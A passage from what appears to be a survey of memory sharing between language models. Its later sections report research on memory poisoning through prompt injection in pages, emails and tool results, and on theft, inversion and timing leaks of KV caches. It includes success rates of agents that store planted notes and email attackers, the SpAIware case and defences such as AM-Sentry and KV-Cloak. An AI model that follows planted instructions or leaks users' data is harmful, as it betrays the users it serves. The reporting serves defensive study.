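| Contrast between both models' attempts | 67.0 | 87.4 | 57.6 | 74.4 |

The 32B model is better at math, scoring 63.8% on MATH500 without any memory, but the 7B model did slightly worse with the 32B model's advice than with none. That drop of 1.6 points is only eight problems out of 500. The 9.4-point gap between the 7B model's scores with the 32B model's advice and with its own is stronger evidence that the source matters. The drop on HumanEval looks bigger, but the score without memory had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs.

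Chang and colleagues suggest that such advice mixes what a problem requires with the habits of the model that solved it. The 32B model may also recommend methods the 7B model can't carry out. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Their remedy is to write advice from the differences between attempts:

1. Both models attempt the same practice problem, and a program checks their answers.
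2. The stronger model's attempt serves as the good example, unless it failed and the other model succeeded.
3. The stronger model compares the attempts and writes short rules that tell a solver what to enforce and what to avoid.
4. The system stores each rule with the type of problem and the names of both models.
5. For a new problem, the system looks for rules about the same type of problem, from comparisons in which the current model took part, and adds the most relevant ones to the context.

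In one example, the weaker attempt at a probability problem treated dependent events as independent. The better attempt took the earlier events into account and listed the cases. With the resulting rule in its context, the model solved another problem on which it had made the same mistake without the rule.

A second model isn't always necessary. Comparing several of the 7B model's own attempts raised its HumanEval score to 73.3%, and adding the 32B model contributed only 1.1 points more. The second model made a larger difference on MATH500, 8.6 points. Memory also still helped when the labels were wrong. When Chang and colleagues swapped the good and bad examples, the 7B model solved 52.9% of the MBPP tasks, about halfway between its scores with no memory and with correctly labelled rules.

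The method gives a known group of models a memory they can share, but the fifth step makes it less suited to upgrades. A newly released model has not been part of any comparisons, so the system has no rules for it until it has attempted the practice problems itself.

### From one coding task to another

Advice also helps more when it is general enough to fit a new task. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories from every benchmark except the one they were about to take. With general insights, GPT-5-mini solved 56.0% of the tasks within three attempts, up from 52.3% without memory, or about 18 more tasks out of roughly 490. With records of the exact commands from earlier tasks, it solved 53.4%.

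Exact commands can mislead an agent that follows them too closely. In one failure, an agent applied a routine for writing files in R to a C++ task. The helpful insights were mostly about working habits, such as inspecting the required output format first or writing a small test before submitting. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the successes by cause, it attributed only 5.5% of them to reusing an algorithm.

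They also swapped memories between models, this time counting single attempts on three of the benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage solved.

| Reader | No memory | Another model's memories | Its own memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 51.8 (DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8 (Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 (GPT-5-mini) | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 (GPT-5-mini) | 41.3 |

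On average, the model being tested did better with another model's memories than with none in all four pairings. In three, it did better still with its own memories, while Qwen3-Coder did equally well with either. The differences are small, and some individual benchmarks showed the opposite.

An operator can also keep the note-taker when the main model changes. In *Learning How to Remember*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to turn records of past tasks into notes. The training favoured notes that helped a separate, frozen model finish tasks in fewer steps. They then attached the note-taker trained for Qwen3-32B to two models from other companies. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, success rose from 42.9% to 63.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 61.4% to 84.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. These gains are over having no memory, so they don't show whether the two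 models would have done as well with notes they wrote themselves.

### Exact records with an approximate index

Goyal and Ray's notes lost facts because a model decided what to keep. The system in *MIGRO* delays that decision until someone asks a question. It saves the text of every message along with the speaker, the time and the order. It can recover this saved version exactly, but not anything removed in its initial clean-up.

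The index can be less precise because it only has to locate a record. The system groups related messages around shared points and stores a short, rounded offset for each message instead of a full vector. In one test, this cut the index from 9.04 MB to 0.80 MB and lowered the answer score by 0.46 points on a scale of 100.

When a question arrives, the system searches by meaning and by wording, and a ranking model helps choose up to 16 messages. The system can add linked or neighbouring messages, up to a total of 2,000 tokens. It then feeds this material into the reader model's input layer as vectors instead of text. Models differ in how they split words into tokens, so the system has to join the fragments first. Without that step, Mistral's score fell by 5.5 points. Another option is to deliver plain text, which the reader model splits itself.

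In the main handover test, the researchers built a memory with Qwen3-4B and gave it to larger Qwen models. They tested each larger model on LoCoMo, a set of 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. The table compares the inherited memory with one that each larger model built for itself from the full history. PlugMem, like Mem0, is a memory system that has a model extract what to store.

| Reader | MIGRO inherited / own | Mem0 inherited / own | PlugMem inherited / own |
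|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 / 55.7 | 53.2 / 54.9 | 44.4 / 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4 / 60.3 | 57.1 / 54.4 | 46.1 / 40.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.3 / 61.8 | 57.2 / 57.2 | 49.2 / 44.7 |

The design should produce the close match in the first column, because the records are the same whichever model is used. During writing, the model only adds a link from a message to an earlier one. PlugMem's results are more surprising. All three larger models did better with the memory written by the 4B model, the smallest, than with their own, by 4.5 to 9.6 points. Like Llama with Qwen's notes, they gained from notes that were better than their own.

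Handovers to other model families gave similar results. Phi scored 49.7 both with the inherited memory and after rebuilding it, while Mistral scored 45.5 and 45.2. With an ordinary keyword search over the same history, Phi scored 38.0 and Mistral 41.6, so the system's method of selecting records raised scores, particularly for Phi.

A new model also has to add to the memory it inherits. In one test, Mistral took over a memory store halfway through the history. With only the inherited half, it scored 6.7 on questions about the second half. When it continued writing to the store, it scored 53.1 on those questions and 45.1 overall, compared with 45.2 overall for a complete rebuild. With Mem0, the overall scores were 43.9 for continued writing and 44.4 for a complete rebuild.

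In *MIGRO*, comparisons within one model and one system are more informative than the absolute scores. The paper uses a combined LoCoMo score that the researchers chose after the runs. That score includes 446 questions on which a model can do well by declining to answer, and Phi scored 31.0 with no memory.

### When facts change

When a memory store keeps every version of a fact, the agent reading it has to work out which one is current. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested this with agents that had to act on something from an earlier session, such as the refund a customer had agreed to. In the hardest tasks, the user had since changed the amount. They ran customer support, IT operations and personal assistant tasks using GPT-4.1 mini with several kinds of memory.

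An agent given all the earlier transcripts in order completed 95% to 100% of these tasks, depending on the domain. An agent given a store that overwrites old values completed 75% to 100%, and one given a summary that a model rewrote after each session completed 70% to 100%. An agent that searched accumulated records completed 35% to 70%. The search returned the old and new amounts side by side without marking which was newer. The current value was among the results in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

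The overwriting store and the search together scored 50% to 80%, lower than the overwriting store alone, because the search brought back outdated values. An operator who keeps the full history for repairs shouldn't automatically show the reader old records alongside current ones.

An agent with accumulated memory could not score lower than one without memory in this test, because the agent without memory never completed a task that depended on an earlier session. But the scoring counts a refund of the wrong amount the same as no refund, although the shop would treat them differently. When a model can score above zero without memory, bad memory can lower its score. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, records of past attempts lowered Qwen3-8B's score on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, from 19.2 to 17.6. Those records were a poor fit for the new tasks, so the result is not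 evidence about the effect of facts that had changed.

Outdated facts can become a bigger problem as the memory store grows. *MoM* (2026) tested HippoRAG-v2, which resolves conflicts only when a question arrives, and reports that it answered 69% of simple questions correctly with a stream of 6,000 tokens but 39% with 262,000. Between 22% and 36% of its answers were out of date. A longer stream is also harder to search, so outdated facts may not explain the whole decline.

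*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agents whose stored lessons got worse as a model kept revising them. In one case, the agent eventually did worse on the same problems the lessons came from. Letting the model add entries but not rewrite old ones raised the score by 6.8 points. Hiding the old entries from the model while it wrote new ones brought the gain to 26.8 points.

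These findings are compatible. A refund has one current amount, so a program can simply replace the old one, but a lesson has no single value to replace, and each rewrite can blur a distinction that mattered. If the original material fits in the context, keeping it unchanged may be best for both facts and lessons. In *EvoMemBench* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash with the raw context ranked first at both retaining and revising facts, while the memory systems were better at retaining facts than at revising them.

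### From small models to large ones

Goyal and Ray's two models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger writer would probably drop fewer codes from its notes and hit its output limit less often, so the 13-point loss is a poor guide to the loss between two frontier models. A more capable reader wouldn't solve the problem of mixed vectors, because it would still never receive the chunk that the search missed.

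Random codes are a severe test of notes because a reader can't infer an omitted code from the rest of the history, whereas it might guess Maya's allergy from three eggless recipes in her notes. But the scripted histories are easier than real ones because they all fit in both models' context windows, so an operator could have used the full transcripts. Notes are most useful for histories that don't fit, which require the writer to leave out more.

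Some of the evidence comes from larger models. Mishra and Mishra found the same weakness in searching for changed facts in spot checks with Claude Sonnet 5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, giving a model another model's memories instead of its own lowered scores by at most 2.5 points, but those memories held working habits, not facts that an agent has to reproduce exactly.

The same-model baselines also don't test whether an instance can take over an unfinished job, because they cover only questions about a finished history or advice for a new task. To continue a job, an instance also needs a record of the previous instance's goal and the approaches that had already failed. An instance could answer all 160 of Goyal and Ray's questions correctly from a memory that omits this information.

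An operator can test a new model on the old store before switching, but a short test may not be enough. Goyal and Ray used 20 of their questions to predict the score on the other 140, and were off by about 10 points on average. A test that small would detect a ruined store but could easily miss the seven-point loss from a half-migrated index.

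## Attack experiments on written memory

A model that receives a memory store usually cannot tell where the notes in it came from. Suppose Maya asks her chat app to summarise a web page of egg-free recipes. Someone has hidden a line in the page that leads the assistant to save a false note saying that Maya prefers to buy from a particular shop. The page leaves the context when the session ends, but the note stays in memory. In later sessions, instances that never processed the page receive this note in the same form as the true one about her daughter's allergy.

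In ordinary *prompt injection*, a model mistakes text in a document for an instruction from its user, and the effect lasts only as long as the document is in the context. Memory poisoning lasts longer because it puts a false note in the store, where it stays without further work by the attacker. Replacing the model doesn't remove the note, since the new model uses the same store.

### Four stages between a page and an action

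A planted note has to get through four stages before it does harm:

1. Exposure: the agent processes material that the attacker controls, such as a web page, an email or a shared file.
2. Writing: the writer stores the attacker's claim, in the original words or its own.
3. Retrieval: a later request brings the note into the context.
4. Action: the reader follows the note in its reply or its use of tools.

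With one letter for each stage, the chance of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(E) \times P(W \mid E) \times P(R \mid W) \times P(A \mid R)$$

If a writer stores 90% of the planted notes it meets, a search returns 90% of those when they matter, and the reader follows half of the notes returned, about 40% of exposures lead to harm. Nearly all the experiments in this section start with the agent already processing the attacker's material, which sets $P(E)$ to 1. They don't measure how often real users run into such material.

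Results also depend on what the attacker can do. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, criticise two earlier attacks for assuming too much access. AgentPoison's attacker can write to the store directly, and MINJA's can talk to the agent as a user. Direct access makes the writing stage certain, so a high success rate in such a test reflects only retrieval and action. Most of the 2026 studies allow the attacker only to supply content that the agent might process. (Tampering with a cache requires access to the servers and is a different kind of attack.)

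### Getting a false memory written

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, gave the attacker control of a single document. One language model proposed hidden wordings and another criticised the failures, until the researchers had a template that worked with many documents and many false memories. They tested it on 700 combinations, 500 with false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs or how the assistant should converse, and 200 with false memories about how an agent should use its tools.

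The table gives percentages. The "written" columns are for models that manage their own memory. The "followed" columns give the share of later sessions in which the model followed the false memory, when that memory was in the context and the user's request was on a related topic.

| Model | Conversation: written | Tool use: written | Conversation: followed | Tool use: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
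| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 42 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 54 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 69 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 83 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 85 | 80 |

A separate model that chose which memories to load picked the false one for 90% to 98% of requests on a related topic and 3% to 18% of unrelated requests. Depending on the model, the full attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related tool tasks. It succeeded for at most 5% of unrelated requests.

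Claude stored far fewer of the tool-use memories. Part of the difference between models comes from the harness, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. But Claude still resisted the tool-use memories fairly well in more permissive setups, which suggests that its training also helps. When a separate program managed the memory, all six models' rates fell, to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for Claude on the conversational memories.

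The quality of the attack matters at least as much. An older method, which hides the false memory in a fake customer review, worked on GPT-5.4 in only 3% of the conversational cases and never on Claude. Testing only that method would have made both models seem nearly safe.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on the companies' own websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their simulations, so the results show that the products are vulnerable but provide little evidence of how often a new attack would work.

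The simplest defence is to tell the model not to form memories from documents. With a basic instruction to this effect, GPT-5.5 still stored 94.6% of the conversational memories. Refining the instruction by automated search cut GPT-5.5's rate to 1.2% and Kimi's to 6.2%. When the attacker could adapt to the refined instruction, the rates rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi, but stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini. The models still saved what users directly asked them to save, so the instruction barely reduces their usefulness.

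### Why memory design matters

Some agents store nearly everything they receive, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade a model to write anything. Torres and colleagues sent disguised emails and calendar invitations to simulated office assistants built on five memory systems, each tested with four models. The assistants saved about 98% of the planted notes, and on average about 60% changed what the assistant did later. Mem0 and ExpeL were the exceptions at the writing stage, as they rewrite incoming material before saving it and sometimes lose the attacker's content.

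Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, ran two personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model to isolate the effect of the agents' design. OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted notes and HERMES stored 67%. Of the stored notes, 17% influenced a later session in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. The overall success rate, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results, was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

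HERMES is better at remembering than OpenClaw but also easier to poison, because it has a looser policy about what to save and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool.

Attackers can also exploit compaction by repeating a claim in several places, because the model that writes the summary tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. This attack worked in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on HERMES, which compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters.

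These tests look at one or two sessions after the attack. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted notes through 155 task sequences, some up to 60 sessions long. The attacker could add text to one tool result, and the agent then continued with ordinary work in email, travel, banking or Slack.

The table's first three columns come from sequences that each stay within one kind of work, with the attacker's text tuned to each memory system. The last column comes from sequences that mix all four kinds of work and start with about 48 harmless conversations already in memory. All figures are percentages.

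| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed in later tasks | Followed, with a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9 | 93.4 | 44.0 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 100.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 95.7 | 72.2 | 46.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 98.9 | 92.8 | 29.8 | 5.3 |

Graphiti stored every planted note but retrieved fewer than a third of them. It keeps the full text of a session but returns only short facts about how things are related, and these often leave out the note's instruction.

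The long history protected the agents mainly because the search had more entries to choose from. Mixing the kinds of work also lowered the rates, but it can't explain Letta's rate of zero, because without the long history Letta followed the planted note in about 15% of mixed tasks. Most benchmarks start with an almost empty store, so they probably overstate the danger to someone who has used an assistant for a year. But even a low rate per task can add up. With Memora, the agent followed the planted note at least once in 45% of the long-history sequences.

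Planted notes also spread, because when an agent follows one, the memory system may record the agent's actions in a new note that repeats the instruction. In A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted material retrieved at least one of these copies. An operator who deletes the original note therefore also has to search for copies. Yang and colleagues did not test any defences.

### Notes that look harmless

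One obvious defence is to check each note before the store accepts it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such checks work against three levels of attack. At the first level, a single record contains the whole falsehood. At the second, the attacker spreads the falsehood over several records that each look plausible, and the harm appears only when the agent retrieves them together. At the third, a record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report.

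The benchmark has 1,227 cases, which the researchers ran on ten models with three kinds of memory. The table covers some of the twelve defences and shows how often the planted material produced the answer the attacker wanted, averaged over the models. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers when there was no attack, which shows how much each defence reduces usefulness.

| Defence | One false record | Several plausible records | Dormant record | Correct without an attack |
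|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
| A language model judging each write | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 93.8 |
| EraseAndCheck | 10.8 | 30.5 | 36.1 | 93.1 |
| Rejecting improbable text | 50.5 | 45.2 | 68.8 | 61.3 |
| Several defences combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |

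The consistency check stopped most of the single false records, but more than a fifth of the other attacks still succeeded. The check examines each record alone, and at the second level no single record is clearly wrong. Some of these attacks failed because the agent did not retrieve all the records together. When the records passed the write-time checks and the agent retrieved all of them, they corrupted the answer in 83.6% of cases.

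To confirm that the planted records were responsible, Gao and colleagues removed them and reran the same requests. Between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct.

Most of the defences reduced accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The exception in the table is the filter that rejects improbable text. It blocked so much legitimate material that accuracy fell by a third, and it hardly reduced the attacks.

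EraseAndCheck comes from research on *certified* defences, which have a mathematical guarantee against a defined class of attacks. It deletes parts of a text and runs a safety filter on what remains, so an attacker can't hide a harmful request from the filter by adding a limited number of words. The guarantee doesn't help when a record contains nothing the filter would recognise as harmful. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) mentions a certified defence by Sharma in a comparison of research on persistent memory attacks, but does not test it.

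### Keeping track of where notes came from

Programs that detect prompt injection look for suspicious wording. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit commands but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. It raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless material. Retraining the detectors or adapting them to memory attacks helped little. Torres and colleagues found a larger gap when they ran PromptArmor with GPT-5.4-mini. In that setup, it caught 85% of their bluntly worded emails and 6% of the polite ones.

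A record of a note's origin gives a defence something to use besides wording. Torres and colleagues built this into AM-Sentry, which decides whether to admit each note. In its middle setting, a language model scores the note from 0 to 1 for usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, type $t$ and origin $o$. Ordinary code then calculates

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad V = t(1 - o)$$

and admits the note if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6. An instruction has $t = 1$ and an untrusted email has $o = 0.2$, so an instruction from such an email gets $V = 0.8$ and AM-Sentry rejects it. The same instruction from the user has $o = 1$ and $V = 0$.

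With these weights, AM-Sentry can admit harmful notes. Contact information has $t = 0.1$, so a false change of address in the same untrusted email gets $V = 0.08$. If the model rates it as essential but completely unreliable, $U$ is 0.6 and AM-Sentry admits it, although redirecting someone's mail is one of the attacks that Torres and colleagues describe. In their tests with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this setting let through at least 70% of the planted notes.

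The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist that covers harm as well as origin, and a second model checks for signs that the note has manipulated the first model. This setting admitted 15% of the planted notes on average with the three stronger models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble applying the checklist.

Torres and colleagues then added a screen that examines notes again at retrieval. This reduced the average success rate of the whole attack to below 12% for the stronger models and to 20% for Llama. In a simulated week of office work with A-MEM, most models' answer scores fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the stricter settings. That is a small loss for the protection gained, but the attackers in this test did not know about the defence. Kimi's results with the refined instruction suggest that informed attackers would do better.

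### From a stored instruction to an action

Leong measured writing to memory and action separately for 29 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The attacker could place documents in a collection that an office agent searches. Two of the three documents in the collection were the attacker's, so the agent was almost certain to see at least one of them. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up the company's rules and save them. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked it to draft a status email. The attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address in any session.

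Seven models sent the email in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. GPT-5.4 stored the instruction in all 40 of its runs but sent no emails at all, because the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied nothing to put in it. These runs therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 would refuse to follow the instruction. When Leong provided the content and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in 20 of 20 runs. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also never sent anything to the attacker in 40 runs, did so in 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

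The wording of the stored note seems to have mattered for those two models. They emailed the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs in which they had stored a plain instruction. In the other 23 runs, they had stored a warning, a request to verify the rule, or nothing about the address, and they never emailed the attacker. Three larger Claude models sometimes kept the attacker's address, but only as part of a security warning. An instance that writes good notes can thus protect a later instance that would otherwise follow the attacker's instruction.

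In a handover, a model that writes memory badly might store an instruction without acting on it, and its successor might then carry it out. Leong raises this possibility but does not demonstrate it.

Leong also compared six defences on nine open models chosen for their vulnerability. Seven of the models gave reproducible results, and on these the attack succeeded every time against five of the defences. Filters on the user's message never received the attacker's text, because it arrived through the document search. Small models that checked the retrieved documents did not flag the text, although three much larger models flagged it in a separate test and raised no false alarms on ten harmless documents. Extra security rules in the system prompt also failed.

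The sixth defence removed the tool that recalls stored notes, and the attack success rate fell to zero. This is drastic, since it also stops the agent from using its memory for anything else. Leong did not measure the effect on tasks that depend on recall.

The limit also works only if the model cannot find the same instruction another way. Without the recall tool, Mistral Large 3 still emailed the attacker in 39 of 40 runs, because it searched the document collection and found the original instruction again. GPT-5.1 did the same in 74 of 99 runs. When Leong also removed the document search, GPT-5.1 did not send the email in any of 285 runs.

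A narrower limit leaves recall in place but deletes forwarding instructions from the recalled text, along with any email address that isn't in the user's current message. On three models, this lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. The limit doesn't cover the document search, and an attacker could get around it by disguising the address. It would also delete a colleague's real address that the user had asked the agent to remember.

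### Planted memories in real products

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to most of its plans that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). By then, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way to abuse it. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that untrusted content could plant an instruction in the memory of the macOS app. The app then sent the attacker everything the user typed and every reply, in the current chat and future ones.

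OpenAI initially closed Rehberger's report as a safety issue, not a security issue, according to TechSpot. Rehberger then built a working demonstration and reported the problem again, and OpenAI issued a partial fix. BGR reports that the fix stopped attackers from using memories to steal chats, and that users can inspect and delete what ChatGPT has stored. The fix didn't stop false notes from entering ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT still accepted them in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests in 2026.

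Companies have since tried something similar to Rehberger's demonstration for marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies designed to plant recommendations. The companies typically hid the prompts behind a button offering an AI summary of a page. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All of the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one security vendor. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website.

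These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many memories changed, and it says the effect varied between assistants and over time. Several behaviours that people had reported earlier no longer occurred in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant.

Such buttons would also be hard to catch by recording where each note came from. The request arrives through the user's own input box, so the system could easily attribute the resulting note to the user, the source AM-Sentry ranks as most trusted.

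## Attack experiments on internal state

Maya can open a false note about her favourite shop, read it and delete it, but she can't do this with a KV cache. The cache for a 4,096-token prompt to Qwen3.5-9B holds about 67 million numbers, and a model that loads them uses them as if it had just computed them. Servers also store, move and share caches separately from the text that produced them, so a cache can reflect a different conversation from the one in the log.

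### Recovering text from a stolen cache

Services usually encrypt the connection between user and server. But *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that they almost always store caches and send them between machines without encryption. Even services that run the model inside protected hardware often keep the cache outside it for speed. The study's attacker has both the cache and the model's weights, as a cloud operator running the model would. An outsider who stole a cache from a company that keeps its weights secret would not have the weights.

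Luo and colleagues tested three ways to recover the text. *Inversion* undoes the model's arithmetic. In the first layer, the model computes a token's value vector from that token alone. Suppose the token's vector is (2, 1) and the layer turns (a, b) into (a + b, b). The cache then holds (3, 1), and anyone who has the weights can subtract to get (2, 1) and look up the token. Most recent models store shorter vectors to save memory. If the layer stored only the sum, 3, the original could be (2, 1) or (1, 2), and inversion would usually fail. It also fails in deeper layers, where each vector mixes information from many tokens.

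In the *collision* attack, the attacker runs a copy of the model, tries a candidate for the next token and compares the resulting cache entry with the stolen one. If they match, the attacker keeps the token and moves on to the next. The attack needs only one layer of the cache, and trying the most probable tokens first speeds it up. With Llama-3.2-1B, limiting the search to the most probable eighth of the vocabulary cut the average time from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds and kept 96.1% of the quality.

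In an *injection* attack, the attacker uses the model to reveal the text by loading the whole stolen cache and adding an instruction to repeat the previous content.

The table shows how similar the recovered text was to the original for 1,000 samples from real chats. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts score below 0.1. The collision results are for an attacker who has also studied the caches of known prompts. Without this preparation, the collision attack scored between 0.45 and 0.92 when the attacker had the right weights.

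| Model that made the cache | Attacker's weights | Inversion, first layer | Collision, first / middle / last layer | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | same | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | same | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | same | 0.07 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | same | 0.23 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | original Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.26 / 0.76 | 0.61 |
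| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.09 |

In the last two rows, the attacker's weights differ from the target model's. The original model's weights are still enough to recover much of the text from a fine-tuned version, but LLaMA-7B's weights are useless against LLaMA-2-7B. The attack, like an operator's reuse of a cache, works only between closely related models.

### A protection and its failure

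Luo and colleagues considered ordinary encryption too slow. In their measurements, encrypting a gigabyte of cache with AES, the standard cipher, took 3,021 milliseconds, nearly as long as the 3,439 milliseconds of prefill that produced it. Adding random noise to the cache was fast, but with Llama-3.2-1B it lowered the score on a reading test from 45.7% to 25.8%, and the collision attack still recovered nearly all of the text.

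Luo and colleagues' alternative, KV-Cloak, took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte, or 0.45% of the prefill time. It divides the cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens, shuffles the tokens within each block and disguises the numbers with secret matrices. Sixteen tokens have about 21 trillion possible orders, and KV-Cloak uses a new one for every block. They argued that this made the secret matrices practically impossible to work out. Their own attacks on KV-Cloak recovered nothing better than random text.

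*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that breaks KV-Cloak. If a prompt repeats a single token, all the rows in a block are identical, so shuffling them changes nothing. Only a marker that KV-Cloak adds to each block still moves, and it has just 16 possible positions. An attacker can compare the results to calculate the secret matrices, which KV-Cloak reuses for other people's requests. The attacker needs read access to the protected caches and must be able to send requests that use the same secrets.

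Across 11 models and 3,000 real prompts, the attack recovered every token in every complete block. It did not directly reveal the order of the tokens within a block. A language model used to reconstruct the order put 29% of tokens in the right position and got one of 602 prompts entirely right. Even without the order, when the attacker knew the rest of a request and had 100 candidates for a password, card number or similar value, the recovered tokens identified the right one 97.5% of the time. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the flaw.

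### Leaks through response times

An attacker without access to the servers can sometimes learn what is in a cache by timing replies. If users share cached prefixes, a request that begins with text already in the cache gets its first token sooner. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes how attackers use a language model to generate likely prompts and then submit them. A fast reply suggests that someone else has sent the same text.

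Suppose a school form has the child's name and allergy on the first line, followed by 1,000 tokens of standard text. Someone who knows the name of Maya's daughter could submit the form with "nuts", "milk" and "eggs" and compare the response times. The server can reuse its cache only up to the first difference, so at the prefill rate Ling and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B, the right allergy would save about 85 milliseconds. If the allergy came in the last 16 tokens, the right guess would save 1.4 milliseconds, which normal variation in load could easily hide. *CacheSolidarity* finds that the strength of the leak depends on prefix length, model size, load and hardware.

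Luo and colleagues consider timing attacks impractical because servers commonly store caches in blocks of 16 tokens, and the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a block has 10<sup>80</sup> possibilities. The argument is good for text the attacker knows nothing about, but on the school form only one word is unknown. In preliminary tests reported in *HIJACKKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) could tell from a single request whether a passage was in a shared cache, with 81.4% accuracy.

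Giving each user a separate cache stops these leaks between users, but *Mirage* (2026) points out that the server then has to process popular text again for every user. Some systems separate only the text that a classifier marks as sensitive, but they still have to recompute that text in full for everyone who sends it. *Isonomy* (2026) aims to isolate every request while keeping throughput close to that of full sharing.

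### Swapping part of one conversation for another

Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, came closest to exchanging memories between identical systems. They saved the caches of four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, from an explanation of the life cycle of a star. They then asked each model for a technical explanation of espresso extraction. Partway through the answer, they overwrote the most recent part of the model's cache with the beginning of its saved cache and let it continue. They call this History Swapping. The visible prompt and the weights stayed the same. To carry out this attack, someone would need write access to the cache, either in storage or while it moves between machines.

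The researchers varied four things besides the model:

- the maximum length of the answer (1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens);
- the moment of the swap (20%, 40% or 60% of the way to that length);
- the share of the cache they replaced (25%, 50% or 75%);
- the layers they changed (all of them, the first quarter or the last quarter).

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations. The researchers overwrote every layer in 108 of them, and the topic changed in 64 of those (about 59%) and in none of the others. Overwriting a quarter of the layers never changed the topic, though it could cause smaller faults. In one case, a swap in the last quarter of the layers made a numbered list go back to 6 after reaching 8.

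Replacing more of the cache changed the type of effect as well as its strength. With the 8-billion-weight model and a swap at about token 819, replacing 25% had no visible effect on the topic for some 800 tokens, after which the model started writing about stars. Replacing 50% made the model repeat strings such as "1000" until it reached the length limit. Replacing 75% made it write about nebulae and supernovae immediately, but it still finished with a table of espresso variables, probably because the request about coffee was in the part of the cache that the researchers had not replaced.

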